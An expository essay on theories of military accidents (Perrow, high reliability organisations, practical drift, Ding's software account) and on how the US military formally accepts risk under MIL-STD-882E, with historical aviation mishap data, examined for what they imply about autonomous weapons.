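# Normal accidents and risk acceptance in military autonomous systems

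## Why complex systems fail: Perrow's theory and its rivals

Armed forces lose people and equipment to accidents as well as to the enemy. Aircraft crash in training, ships collide, and units fire on their own side. No military expects to eliminate these losses, and many have formal procedures for deciding which hazards to accept. Since the 1980s researchers have debated whether organisations that run dangerous technology can prevent serious accidents. The American sociologist Charles Perrow started the debate with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argued that in some systems nobody can. The debate now extends to autonomous weapons.

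Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human choosing the particular target. If an operator can watch and stop it, it is a supervised autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected, as when a missile homes in on an aircraft its crew has picked out. Military writers say the human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene in time. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for a Washington think tank, used this scheme to examine how the risk of autonomous weapons differs from that of other weapons.

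Armies already accept that pilots crash and gunners hit their own side. This long record of human error is an argument for judging machine accidents the same way. Anyone who favors a different standard has to show that machine accidents are harder to foresee or stop, or that they harm people who never agreed to the risk. Theories of accidents matter here because they disagree about which accidents are avoidable, and it makes little sense to accept a loss that somebody could easily have prevented.

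### Perrow's two axes

Perrow began from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail now and then, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms. These work against failures that someone foresaw. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow explained that trouble comes when two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer anticipated and no training course covered.

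How likely this is depends on the first of his two axes, the kind of interactions a system has. An assembly line has linear interactions, so a fault in the middle does not combine in a surprising way with a fault near the end. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can spread by a route outside the production sequence. Perrow called this interactive complexity, meaning that a system's parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see. Crowded equipment, components that serve several functions, feedback loops and indirect instrument readings all add to it.

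The other axis is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads quickly from one part to the next, with little time or slack to stop it. Steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and only one method will reach the goal. A loosely coupled system leaves room to improvise. For example, a university that loses a teacher can find another. Perrow plotted a range of systems on the two axes, and some of them appear below.

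| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Post offices, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

A dam can fail disastrously, but in ways engineers understand. Perrow called such a failure a component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected sequence. A system accident, or normal accident, requires several failures that interact unexpectedly, and it belongs in the top right-hand corner of the chart. "Normal" here does not mean frequent. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed summary of *Normal Accidents*, gives Perrow's rough figures for American nuclear power. Plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. About a tenth of these described accidents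 rather than minor incidents, and 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents were system accidents, or perhaps 15 to 30 a year.

Perrow's model case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Pumps in the secondary cooling circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had produced a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights showing that the valves were closed. Heat and pressure built up in the reactor. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut while a third of the coolant drained over 140 minutes.

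All of these failures happened within the first thirteen seconds. The operators then made matters worse by cutting back the emergency water supply, as their training required when the system seemed to be filling up. More than half the core melted before the plant was under control, and the rest might have melted too if a newcomer had not seen what was wrong about two hours in. According to Perrow, three of the four failures had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone.

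Perrow saw a dilemma about command in such cases. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move too fast for discussion and only those at the top of the organisation see the whole system. Complexity requires decentralised control, because only the person at the panel has a chance of making sense of a strange combination of faults. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both at once, and found that designers and managers tended to favour central control. An autonomous weapon is more centralised than any human chain of command, because people fix its behaviour beforehand and nobody on the scene has discretion over a particular shot.

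Others have since applied the theory to software. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy argued in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that AI systems are growing more complex and will increasingly interact directly with one another, so a normal accident will eventually happen. Scharre made the same argument about weapons, writing that better testing makes failure in a complex system less likely, but that some failure is inevitable over a long enough period.

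### Whose risk, and which technologies

An accident can be inevitable and still be acceptable, and Perrow did not want to close down every hazardous industry. Whether a risk was acceptable depended heavily on who would be hurt. Perrow divided victims into four classes: the operators of a system; people who use it or work around it without controlling it, such as a ship's passengers; innocent bystanders; and fetuses and future generations. Perrow thought risks to operators might be bearable, risks to users and bystanders less so, and risks to future generations least of all. Operators have some choice about the risk and are paid for taking it, while the unborn are exposed to the danger and get none of the benefit.

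Perrow then sorted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of their alternatives. According to Ohio University's summary, he would abandon those with high potential for catastrophe and low-cost alternatives, a group in which he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic. Perrow admitted that these placings were impressionistic, and a reader who estimates a higher cost for the alternatives to nuclear power will move it to another group.

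Perrow's classes of victim apply only roughly to war. A pilot who dies in a crash is an operator, a soldier in the cabin is a user, and a villager under the flight path is a bystander. But a pilot shot down by an allied missile battery is a bystander to that battery, though hardly to the war. Still, many of the losses that armed forces have grown used to fall on trained people who serve in or near the machine that fails. When an uncrewed autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, its operator will seldom be among the dead, which by Perrow's reckoning makes the same number of deaths harder to accept.

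### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, noticed that some hazardous organisations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's argument implied. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity company, and flight operations on two nuclear-powered US aircraft carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*. Organisations that run hazardous systems with very few serious accidents came to be known as high reliability organisations.

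The carriers were the most surprising case, because jets took off and landed on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons, and the crew turned over almost completely every forty months or so. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, credited the ships' performance largely to habits that were not fully written down anywhere. A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations the crew worked more like a group of colleagues. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flying if they saw a danger, without asking permission, and was not punished for being wrong. This is a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma, since the same crew could switch between centralised and decentralised control from one moment to the next.

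The crews also checked each other constantly. Before each landing, teams set the four engines controlling the wires that stop the aircraft, and as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening in on the settings. By April 1987, there had been 250,000 landings on the *Enterprise*, requiring about a million settings, without one recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced personnel estimated that the whole fleet had six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. The researchers also saw how much this record depended on training. When one carrier lost two weeks of preparation to save money, the risks to crew and equipment visibly rose.

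The Berkeley researchers made more modest claims about these findings than many of their later admirers did. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, recalls that they chose organisations they already knew were performing well, did not intend a representative sample, and did not set out to give recommendations. Rochlin came to regret the "high reliability" label because it suggested that an organisation had met a fixed standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Roberts pointed out in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units they had observed were parts of larger organisations and not necessarily typical of them. La Porte denied that the work competed with Perrow's. It was the political scientist Scott Sagan who set the two theories against each other, in a 1993 study of nuclear weapons safety. Perrow suspected that the researchers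 had grown too close to the crews.

For military purposes, the largest gap in the carrier studies is that they took place in peacetime. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in war. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) developed this point in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argued that a carrier on exercise can cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence, so safety rarely conflicts with the mission, whereas in combat it does so constantly. The argument is plausible, but they found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war. One of their two examples of combat stress, the grounding of the *Enterprise*, in fact happened off San Diego and may have been partly due to a demanding training exercise.

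### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to an operation that protected the Kurdish population by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the area. In clear skies, the fighter pilots checked the helicopters with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft by radio and marks it as friendly if it answers correctly. They got no reliable friendly answer, flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired, with no machine choosing targets at any stage. The crew of an American radar aircraft, who were responsible for controlling the airspace, did not stop them.

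In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the US Army officer Scott Snook attributed the shootdown to what he called practical drift, the slow movement of local practice away from written procedure. Planners write strict rules for the worst case. Over months or years of quiet operation, the rules seem clumsy, and each unit adjusts them to suit its own work. These adjustments are sensible and do no harm while the units have little to do with each other. They become dangerous when the units suddenly depend on each other, because each acts as if the others were still following the original rules.

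In Iraq, the written order required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft flew in. Army helicopters had long been flying in before the sweep, but the F-15 pilots believed they were the first to arrive that morning. The helicopter crews also habitually kept the IFF code for flights outside the zone, while the fighters were checking for the code used inside it.

Perrow admired Snook's analysis (though his summary wrongly puts the event in Iran in 1991) and judged that the hundreds of corrective steps taken afterwards were largely irrelevant. Snook's account is more awkward for the reliability researchers, who had praised front-line crews for adapting the rules to the task. Such adaptation can become practical drift when nobody keeps track of its combined effect. Snook's account also weakens an argument that commanders find natural, that a system must be safe if it has operated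 safely for years.

### Ding's earlier causes

All of these explanations start with equipment that a military organisation already has. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that this is too late for software. He cites an estimate from a study of military aviation accidents that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" model: officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds to them, and users try the system only near the end. According to Ding, this means that displays and controls end up confusing, nobody discovers how crews will really use the system, and crews report faults when a redesign costs too much.

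An example from the 1991 Gulf War shows how this differs from Perrow's theory. A Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Ding does not consider this a normal accident, because the cause was well understood, and thinks a better Army culture would not have prevented it either. The claim about culture is open to dispute, since an army that was better at passing on warnings might have told its crews to restart the computer.

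Ding's main cases include the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017. Ten sailors died. The ship's steering controls were on touch screens, and in backup mode its navigation system allowed several stations to take over the steering, which left the crew confused about who controlled what. The developers had not consulted the Navy's human factors specialists, and crews the Navy surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding finds the same pattern in the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems. The software that scheduled the 2021 airlift from Kabul is Ding's contrasting case, a success whose developers worked closely with its users throughout.

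Ding grants that the Kabul software had proved successful on only one mission, and that the *McCain*'s crew was exhausted, poorly trained on the system and sailing in very crowded waters. Perrow remarked that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, and nobody looks at the plants that had both and suffered no accident. The same problem arises here, because many military systems came out of a waterfall process, and three accidents do not show how much more dangerous it made them.

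### What investigators should find

Ding compares what an investigator would expect to find under his theory and under each of its two older rivals. The table below adapts that comparison and adds Snook's theory.

| Theory | Evidence to expect after an accident | When people made the decisive choices |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Small failures that combined in a way nobody foresaw, with no one seriously at fault | In design, and later in operation |
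| High reliability | Poor training, or a mistake that grew because the organisation failed to catch it | After the system entered service |
| Practical drift | Local habits far from the written rules, each harmless by itself | Over long periods of routine operation |
| Software development | Known or predictable flaws that users had no early chance to correct | In contracts and requirements, often a decade or more before |

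Real accidents tend to provide some evidence for every theory, which makes it hard to say that any of them has failed. Critics have pressed this objection hardest against Perrow. They argue that an accident in a complex, tightly coupled system confirms his theory, while the absence of one is taken to mean only that it hasn't happened yet. Better management does not count against the theory either, because Perrow held that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices, as Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) report in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*. And an accident with a simple cause is not counted as a system accident. Perrow excluded Bhopal and Chernobyl from the theory for this sort of reason, although Rochlin and colleagues had listed both as meeting its criteria.

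Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, blamed the difficulty on loose definitions. Perrow gave examples of complexity and coupling but no way to measure them, and he placed whole industries at a single point on the chart although designs within an industry vary widely. Accident records do not match these positions. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash, yet mining, which sits low on the chart, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have guessed a system's position partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

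Part of this criticism can be answered. Perrow's theory concerns the kind of accident a system has, not how many deaths each industry causes. Deaths in mines result from component failures, as he predicted. Researchers can also avoid the circularity by measuring complexity and coupling from the design before they count the accidents. Perrow reports that Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker did this for petroleum plants in 1999 and that their results support the theory, but this is weak evidence because it is one study of one industry, reported by the theory's own author.

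The exchange weakens Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable more than it weakens his two axes, complexity and coupling. Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling make systems more dangerous. They deny that these properties are fixed for a whole class of technology, because engineers can separate parts, remove hazards or build in delay, though this usually makes the system less efficient. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept aircraft and sectors apart. Such changes often make a weapon slower, and speed may be the reason for automating it. How much risk to take for the sake of speed is a moral and political question that engineers can inform but cannot settle, as Dulac and colleagues say of such trade-offs generally.

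## How a military formally accepts a risk: the US system safety standard

In the US military, risk acceptance means that an official reads an assessment of what could go wrong with a new weapon, how badly and how often, and agrees in writing that people may use it despite a known hazard. The method comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which applies to all kinds of defence equipment and to software.

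The 2012 edition, as amended in September 2023, still appears to be in force. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard. A working group was to recommend whether to revise it as MIL-STD-882F, adopt a non-government standard or cancel it. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, still cites the amended 2012 text in its safety rules, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program*, issued on 1 May 2026.

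### From hazard to remaining risk

The process has eight steps. A project team writes down its approach, identifies hazards, rates the risk of each, looks for ways to reduce it, applies them and checks that they work. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and the team keeps monitoring the system while it is in service. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. By that definition, an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people has caused a mishap even if every part worked as built.

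Suppose engineers find that a fuel pipe on a crewed aircraft runs close to a hot air duct. They should first try to remove the hazard by routing the pipe elsewhere. If that is not feasible, they can change the design to make a fire less likely or less severe, perhaps with a double-walled pipe. The next option is an engineered device such as an automatic extinguisher, followed by a fire alarm. Signs, procedures, training and protective clothing come last, and teams should avoid relying on these alone for a hazard that could kill.

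The ranking reflects the view that people are unreliable safeguards. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex puts the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If a team there relies on human intervention as its main safeguard, it must not rate the accident as less likely than "occasional", the middle of the five working probability levels. The centre wrote this rule for test facilities, but the same reasoning would apply to an autonomous weapon whose main safeguard is a human supervisor.

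### The risk matrix

Severity has four categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant, irreversible environmental damage or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day's work or cause at least $100,000 of damage, and anything smaller is negligible. The table gives the risk level for each combination of severity and probability, with the standard's example numerical bands.

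| Probability | Chance of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
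| Eliminated | None | – | – | – | – |

The top severity category, catastrophic, starts at a single death. It therefore includes both a flaw that could kill one mechanic and a flaw that could make hundreds of identical weapons fire on friendly troops. The standard can rank these two risks differently only by their probability. The categories also do not distinguish bystanders from operators, whereas Perrow thought bystanders' deaths were harder to accept. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, report that the 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm and a duty to identify requirements for reducing it. The changes they list do not include a separate severity category for civilian deaths.

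The "remote" probability band runs from one in a million to one in a thousand, so its upper limit is a thousand times its lower limit. The committee that chose the numbers for an earlier edition of the standard had too few levels to lower the probability by a factor of ten each time, so it used a larger step here.

### Who signs

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, ties each risk level to a rank of official:

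- **High:** the component acquisition executive, who heads buying for an armed service, or the Pentagon's own acquisition executive.
- **Serious:** an official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of related projects.
- **Medium and low:** the program manager, who runs the single project.

Before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, a user representative of the same rank as the signing official must formally agree. The title of the middle-ranking official who accepts risk is changing. In November 2025, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the program executive offices (Lopez, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, 2026). The Air Force made the change on 4 July 2026 (AFACPO, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026).

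A fire from the fuel pipe could kill the crew, so its severity is catastrophic whatever the probability. Suppose engineers estimate a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal fire over the life of one aircraft. That probability is "occasional", which makes the risk high, so the service's acquisition executive must sign to accept it. The engineers then fit a better pipe and lower the estimate to 1 in 5,000. That probability is "remote", which makes the risk serious, so the program executive officer can sign. Both decisions need the users' agreement. If the estimate fell below one in a million, the risk would be medium and the program manager could accept it without that agreement.

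For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the first estimate implies about two fatal fires, and the second implies roughly an 18 per cent chance of at least one. An estimate of 1 in 900,000 would also count as remote, and the same official would sign for it as for the second estimate, although it implies that the fleet will almost certainly never have such a fire.

The choice of unit can matter even more. A team may measure probability over an item's life, per flight hour or per missile firing, as long as it records its definition. If each aircraft flies 8,000 hours in its life, a 1 in 500 chance per lifetime is only 1 in 4 million per flight hour, which counts as improbable. The decision to accept the risk then passes from the head of buying for the whole service to the manager of one project, though the aircraft are no safer. A team under pressure has a motive to choose the unit that makes the risk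 look lower, and only a reviewer who reads the definition will notice.

Organisations may also adapt the scheme with approval. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, for example, the centre's commander accepts high risks without needing prior agreement from anyone outside the centre.

### Mishap classes and rates

Once a system is in service, accident records can show whether the risk estimates were right. If a risk turns out to be higher than the team thought, an official has to accept it again. Some organisations also track past decisions. For example, AFLCMC (2023), an Air Force centre that manages weapons projects, requires a database of the high and serious risks that senior officials have accepted.

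The US military classifies mishaps by the harm they caused. A Class A mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or damage above a threshold that the Pentagon raised from $2 million to $2.5 million in October 2019. Under the 2019 thresholds, Class B covers permanent partial disability, three or more people hospitalized or at least $600,000 of damage. Class C covers injuries that cause lost working time and damage of at least $60,000. The risk matrix uses different sums, so a $3 million accident in which nobody is hurt is Class A but only "critical" in the matrix.

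In aviation, the mishap rate is the number of mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, so a fleet with 12 Class A mishaps in 800,000 hours has a rate of 1.5. The rate excludes losses to direct enemy action. Raising the cost threshold lowers the rate without making flying safer, while inflation raises the rate by pushing more mishaps over the threshold. Flight hours are a sensible measure for aircraft that fly for decades, but the number of launches would be more informative for an attack drone that is destroyed on its only flight.

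### Why software gets separate treatment

An engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps. Software seldom has such a record, because developers usually write it for one system. It also does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day and cause trouble whenever the right conditions arise, as the Patriot's timing error did at Dhahran. The Department of Defense therefore has teams grade each software function by how much control it has and how much harm it could do.

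| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of safe detection and intervention |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups for each hazard |
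| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information |

The category names do not match the usual terms for weapons. A supervised autonomous weapon could fall into category 2 if a safeguard has time to stop it, and into category 1 if not. A flight control computer could be in category 1 although it never chooses a target, and a radar display could be in category 2 even when a human fires every shot.

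The category and the severity together determine how much work the team must do. For autonomous software that could cause a catastrophic or critical mishap, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. For influential software that could contribute to a death, the team does not have to analyse the design or code. If a team skips work required at the most demanding level, the software's contribution counts as a high risk. The program manager must then either pay for the work or make a case for accepting the risk. A service can therefore field autonomous software without the full analysis if its acquisition executive formally accepts the risk.

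All this works best when people have written the software's rules. A reviewer can trace an instruction such as "do not fire inside this zone" to particular lines of code. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and a reviewer cannot point to any one of them as the rule for recognising a tank. Inspecting the code can confirm that a computer runs the model correctly, but not that the model will recognise an ambulance in fog, so most of the assurance has to come from tests.

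Tests of a learned model can produce an error rate, which the standard does not expect for software. But the rate holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, so an "improbable" rating would take about three million trials without an error. Simulators can run that many, but an enemy will try to create situations that the simulator left out. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour where no one expected it to, so earlier test results may no longer apply. The Department of Defense acknowledges that system safety engineering must develop further to deal with autonomy and AI.

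Perrow's theory poses a problem for both hardware and software, because a team can only rate a hazard that somebody has thought of. The standard's guidance on software warns that mishaps in software-heavy systems will probably come from combinations of hardware, software and human errors. The standard also includes a method for analysing several connected systems together, but contractors have to use it only if their contract specifies it.

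### The British rule and the Nimrod

British practice requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from a 1949 court case over a miner's death, in which the judges held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a modification costs £1 million and removes a 1 in 25 chance that a fleet will lose an aircraft with ten people aboard. On average it saves 0.4 lives. At £2 million for each death prevented, roughly the figure British officials use, the benefit is £800,000, leaving aside the price of the aircraft. The modification would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British rule would probably require it, because £1 million is not grossly more than £800,000.

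The American standard also calls for the lowest acceptable risk, but "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". It defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further measures. This makes clear who is responsible but gives that person little help in deciding. The British rule offers a test that an outsider can apply, though it depends as much as the American standard does on people listing the hazards honestly.

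On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air duct. The danger had built up through modifications made years apart. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case, a document meant to show that the aircraft was acceptably safe, but it missed the danger.

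Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had handed over its part with 40 per cent of the hazards still open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but shorten them and rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none.

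The review also led to an independent regulator for British military aviation. American reforms may be moving away from such independence. An Air Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that acquisition executives answered for results without directly controlling functions such as staffing, contracting and airworthiness, and that spreading this authority across central offices was inefficient. If airworthiness moves under these executives, the officials who certify an aircraft as safe will report to the executive responsible for delivering it on time.

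### A commander's decision

Commanders in combat also accept risks, but for different reasons and with less time. The Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026), which leaves acquisition to other rules, says commanders should accept a risk only when the benefit significantly outweighs the possible loss, and should refuse any risk the mission does not need. It also says they must not let the assessment delay necessary action. Unlike an acquisition official, who can send a design back for another year's work, a commander usually has to choose among the weapons already at hand.

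A commander also has to count the enemy among the hazards. A U.S. Army article applies the Army's risk matrix to a division crossing a river in a major war. It rates attacks by enemy helicopters and artillery as both "frequent" and "catastrophic", which makes the initial risk "extremely high", and the risk is still "high" after every precaution. The article argues that the method works for units up to a company but not for larger formations. Most big attacks would presumably get the same rating, which would not help a commander choose between two crossing sites.

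This changes which option is safe. For an acquisition official, keeping a doubtful air defence system out of service removes the risk that it will shoot down a friendly aircraft. For a commander under missile attack, switching it off may cause more deaths than it prevents. But the commander's decision covers one operation, while the official's may cover thirty years of use in places nobody has yet thought of. With an autonomous weapon, the commander depends heavily on the official's earlier decision, because the tests the official relied on are almost the unit's only way to judge how the weapon will behave near a column of refugees.

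## Military aircraft: heavy losses accepted, then reduced

Between December 1941 and August 1945, the US Army Air Forces lost 14,903 people and 13,873 aircraft in accidents inside the continental United States, or about 11 people and 10 aircraft a day. Of the 52,651 accidents, 6,039 were fatal. Tillman (2011) calculates the daily averages and quotes the other figures from the Army Air Forces (1945) statistical digest.

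*Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945* (Mireles, 2024) lists 6,350 fatal accidents in training and transport, with more than 15,530 deaths and 7,100 aircraft lost. Its death toll is close to that of the earlier count, but its aircraft total is lower, probably because it leaves out accidents in which nobody died. That total is still well above the roughly 4,500 aircraft that the same force lost in combat against Japan.

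The death rate among student pilots in training rose from 13 per 1,000 before the war to 20 per 1,000 during it, according to Time's *Army & Navy*, a wartime report. The government's Office of War Information still agreed with most airmen that the Army had done well to keep accidents down, given how fast it was expanding, how inexperienced its recruits were and how demanding the new aircraft had become.

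### The US Navy's change to jets

Losses remained far above modern levels in peacetime. Rubel (2010), a former naval aviator, reports in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* that the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 aircrew in 1954. Between 1949 and 1988, the two services lost almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 aircrew. That period included three wars, but accidents caused the vast majority of the aircraft losses.

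Early jets were hard to fly and especially hard to land on a ship. They approached the deck faster than propeller aircraft, their engines responded slowly to the throttle, and they burned fuel so quickly that a pilot could not wait long for a better chance to land. During the Korean War, one carrier group tried to transfer 64 Panther jets from a departing carrier to its replacement. The sea was rough, bad weather ashore left no airfield to divert to, and the staff had not allowed for how little time the jets could stay in the air. The pilots had to land on the pitching decks, and they wrecked many aircraft.

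The Navy's leaders pressed on because they feared that Soviet jet bombers could destroy carriers that had no fast interceptors, and because the new US Air Force was telling Congress that long-range bombers with atomic weapons had made naval aviation unnecessary. The Navy therefore ordered some models into production before flight testing was complete. It also spread contracts among several manufacturers, hoping that at least one design would work. Twenty-two new Navy fighters made their first flights between 1945 and 1959, compared with five in the following 46 years.

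Squadrons came to expect the losses. A pilot in a night-fighter squadron at Atlantic City in the early 1950s recalled that when a detachment left for a carrier, the rest of the squadron more or less wrote off its aircraft and tended to be almost as pessimistic about its pilots.

Rubel's most striking example is the F-8 Crusader, a supersonic fighter of the late 1950s. Of the 1,261 built, 1,106, or about seven in eight, had been in mishaps by the time the Navy retired the type. Rubel overstates the losses by writing as if all 1,106 were destroyed, since a damaged aircraft can often fly again. Even so, few pilots today would expect to fly a type with that mishap record.

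### How the rate fell

Some of the improvement came from equipment. On a straight carrier deck, a jet that missed the arresting wires kept going towards a barrier and the aircraft parked beyond it. The angled deck pointed the landing area out over the side of the ship, so a pilot who missed the wires could take off and try again. Lights and lenses showed pilots whether they were coming in too high or too low. Arresting wires on runways ashore stopped aircraft that would otherwise have run off the end.

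Changing how people flew took longer. Naval aviators had learned from their instructors' personal advice, with few written procedures, and took pride in individual technique. This had worked tolerably with simple propeller aircraft that all handled similarly. Rubel says the Navy's culture lagged behind its technology by more than a decade, and attributes most of the mishaps to aircrew error, often made worse by poor design.

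In 1953 James Flatley, a decorated wartime pilot, wrote a highly critical report on naval aviation safety that led to many of the reforms. The Navy set up replacement training squadrons to teach new pilots to fly the aircraft they would use in the fleet. It trained safety officers and flight surgeons, improved its accident investigations and published a magazine about crashes and near misses. Its first safety agency had only 25 staff, while the Air Force's had 525. In the early 1960s the Navy introduced standard operating manuals, known as NATOPS. Some pilots objected that following one approved method would leave them less able to improvise in an emergency.

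The table gives serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. The naval figures up to 2003 come from Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety*, and the 2013 figure comes from Navy Times (2015). The Air Force figures come from two Air & Space Forces Magazine articles, *A Plague of Accidents* (2004) and, for 2009, *USAF's Flying Mishap Rate Is Down*. The 2025 figures come from Naval Safety Command's mishap statistics (2026).

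| Year | Navy and Marine Corps | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 | – |
| 1947 | – | 44.22 |
| 1953 | 51.2 | – |
| 1959 | – | Below 10 for the first time |
| 1983 | – | Below 2 for the first time |
| 1999–2003 | 1.89 (average) | 1.39 (2003 only) |
| 2009 | – | 0.80 |
| 2013 | 0.48 (Navy, crewed aircraft) | – |
| 2025 | 1.46 (Navy) and 1.40 (Marine Corps), crewed aircraft in flight | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the definition of a serious mishap has changed. In 1945, naval aviation recorded 13,201 such mishaps but only 6,497 destroyed aircraft. But changing definitions cannot explain most of the fall, because the 1945 rate for destroyed aircraft alone was about 41 per 100,000 hours, 28 times the Navy's 2025 rate for all Class A mishaps in crewed flight.

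The Navy introduced these reforms while manufacturers were building better aircraft, so it is harder to tell how much each reform contributed. According to Rubel, the Navy did not match the Air Force's rate until the late 1980s, when the F/A-18 Hornet, a more reliable and forgiving fighter, had arrived in large numbers. This suggests procedures and training could not fully make up for difficult aircraft.

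### West Germany's Starfighters

West Germany's parliament approved the purchase of the American F-104 Starfighter in November 1958, according to a lecture at HAW Hamburg (2014). Lockheed had designed it as a light, single-engined interceptor. The German air force wanted it to intercept bombers, attack ground targets and fly reconnaissance, often at low level and in poor weather. The German version, the F-104G, therefore needed extensive changes to its airframe and equipment. Hilz (2025), in *Downfall of Lockheed's F-104 Starfighter*, attributes the choice to NATO's nuclear plans and a desire for closer ties with the United States, and considers it hasty.

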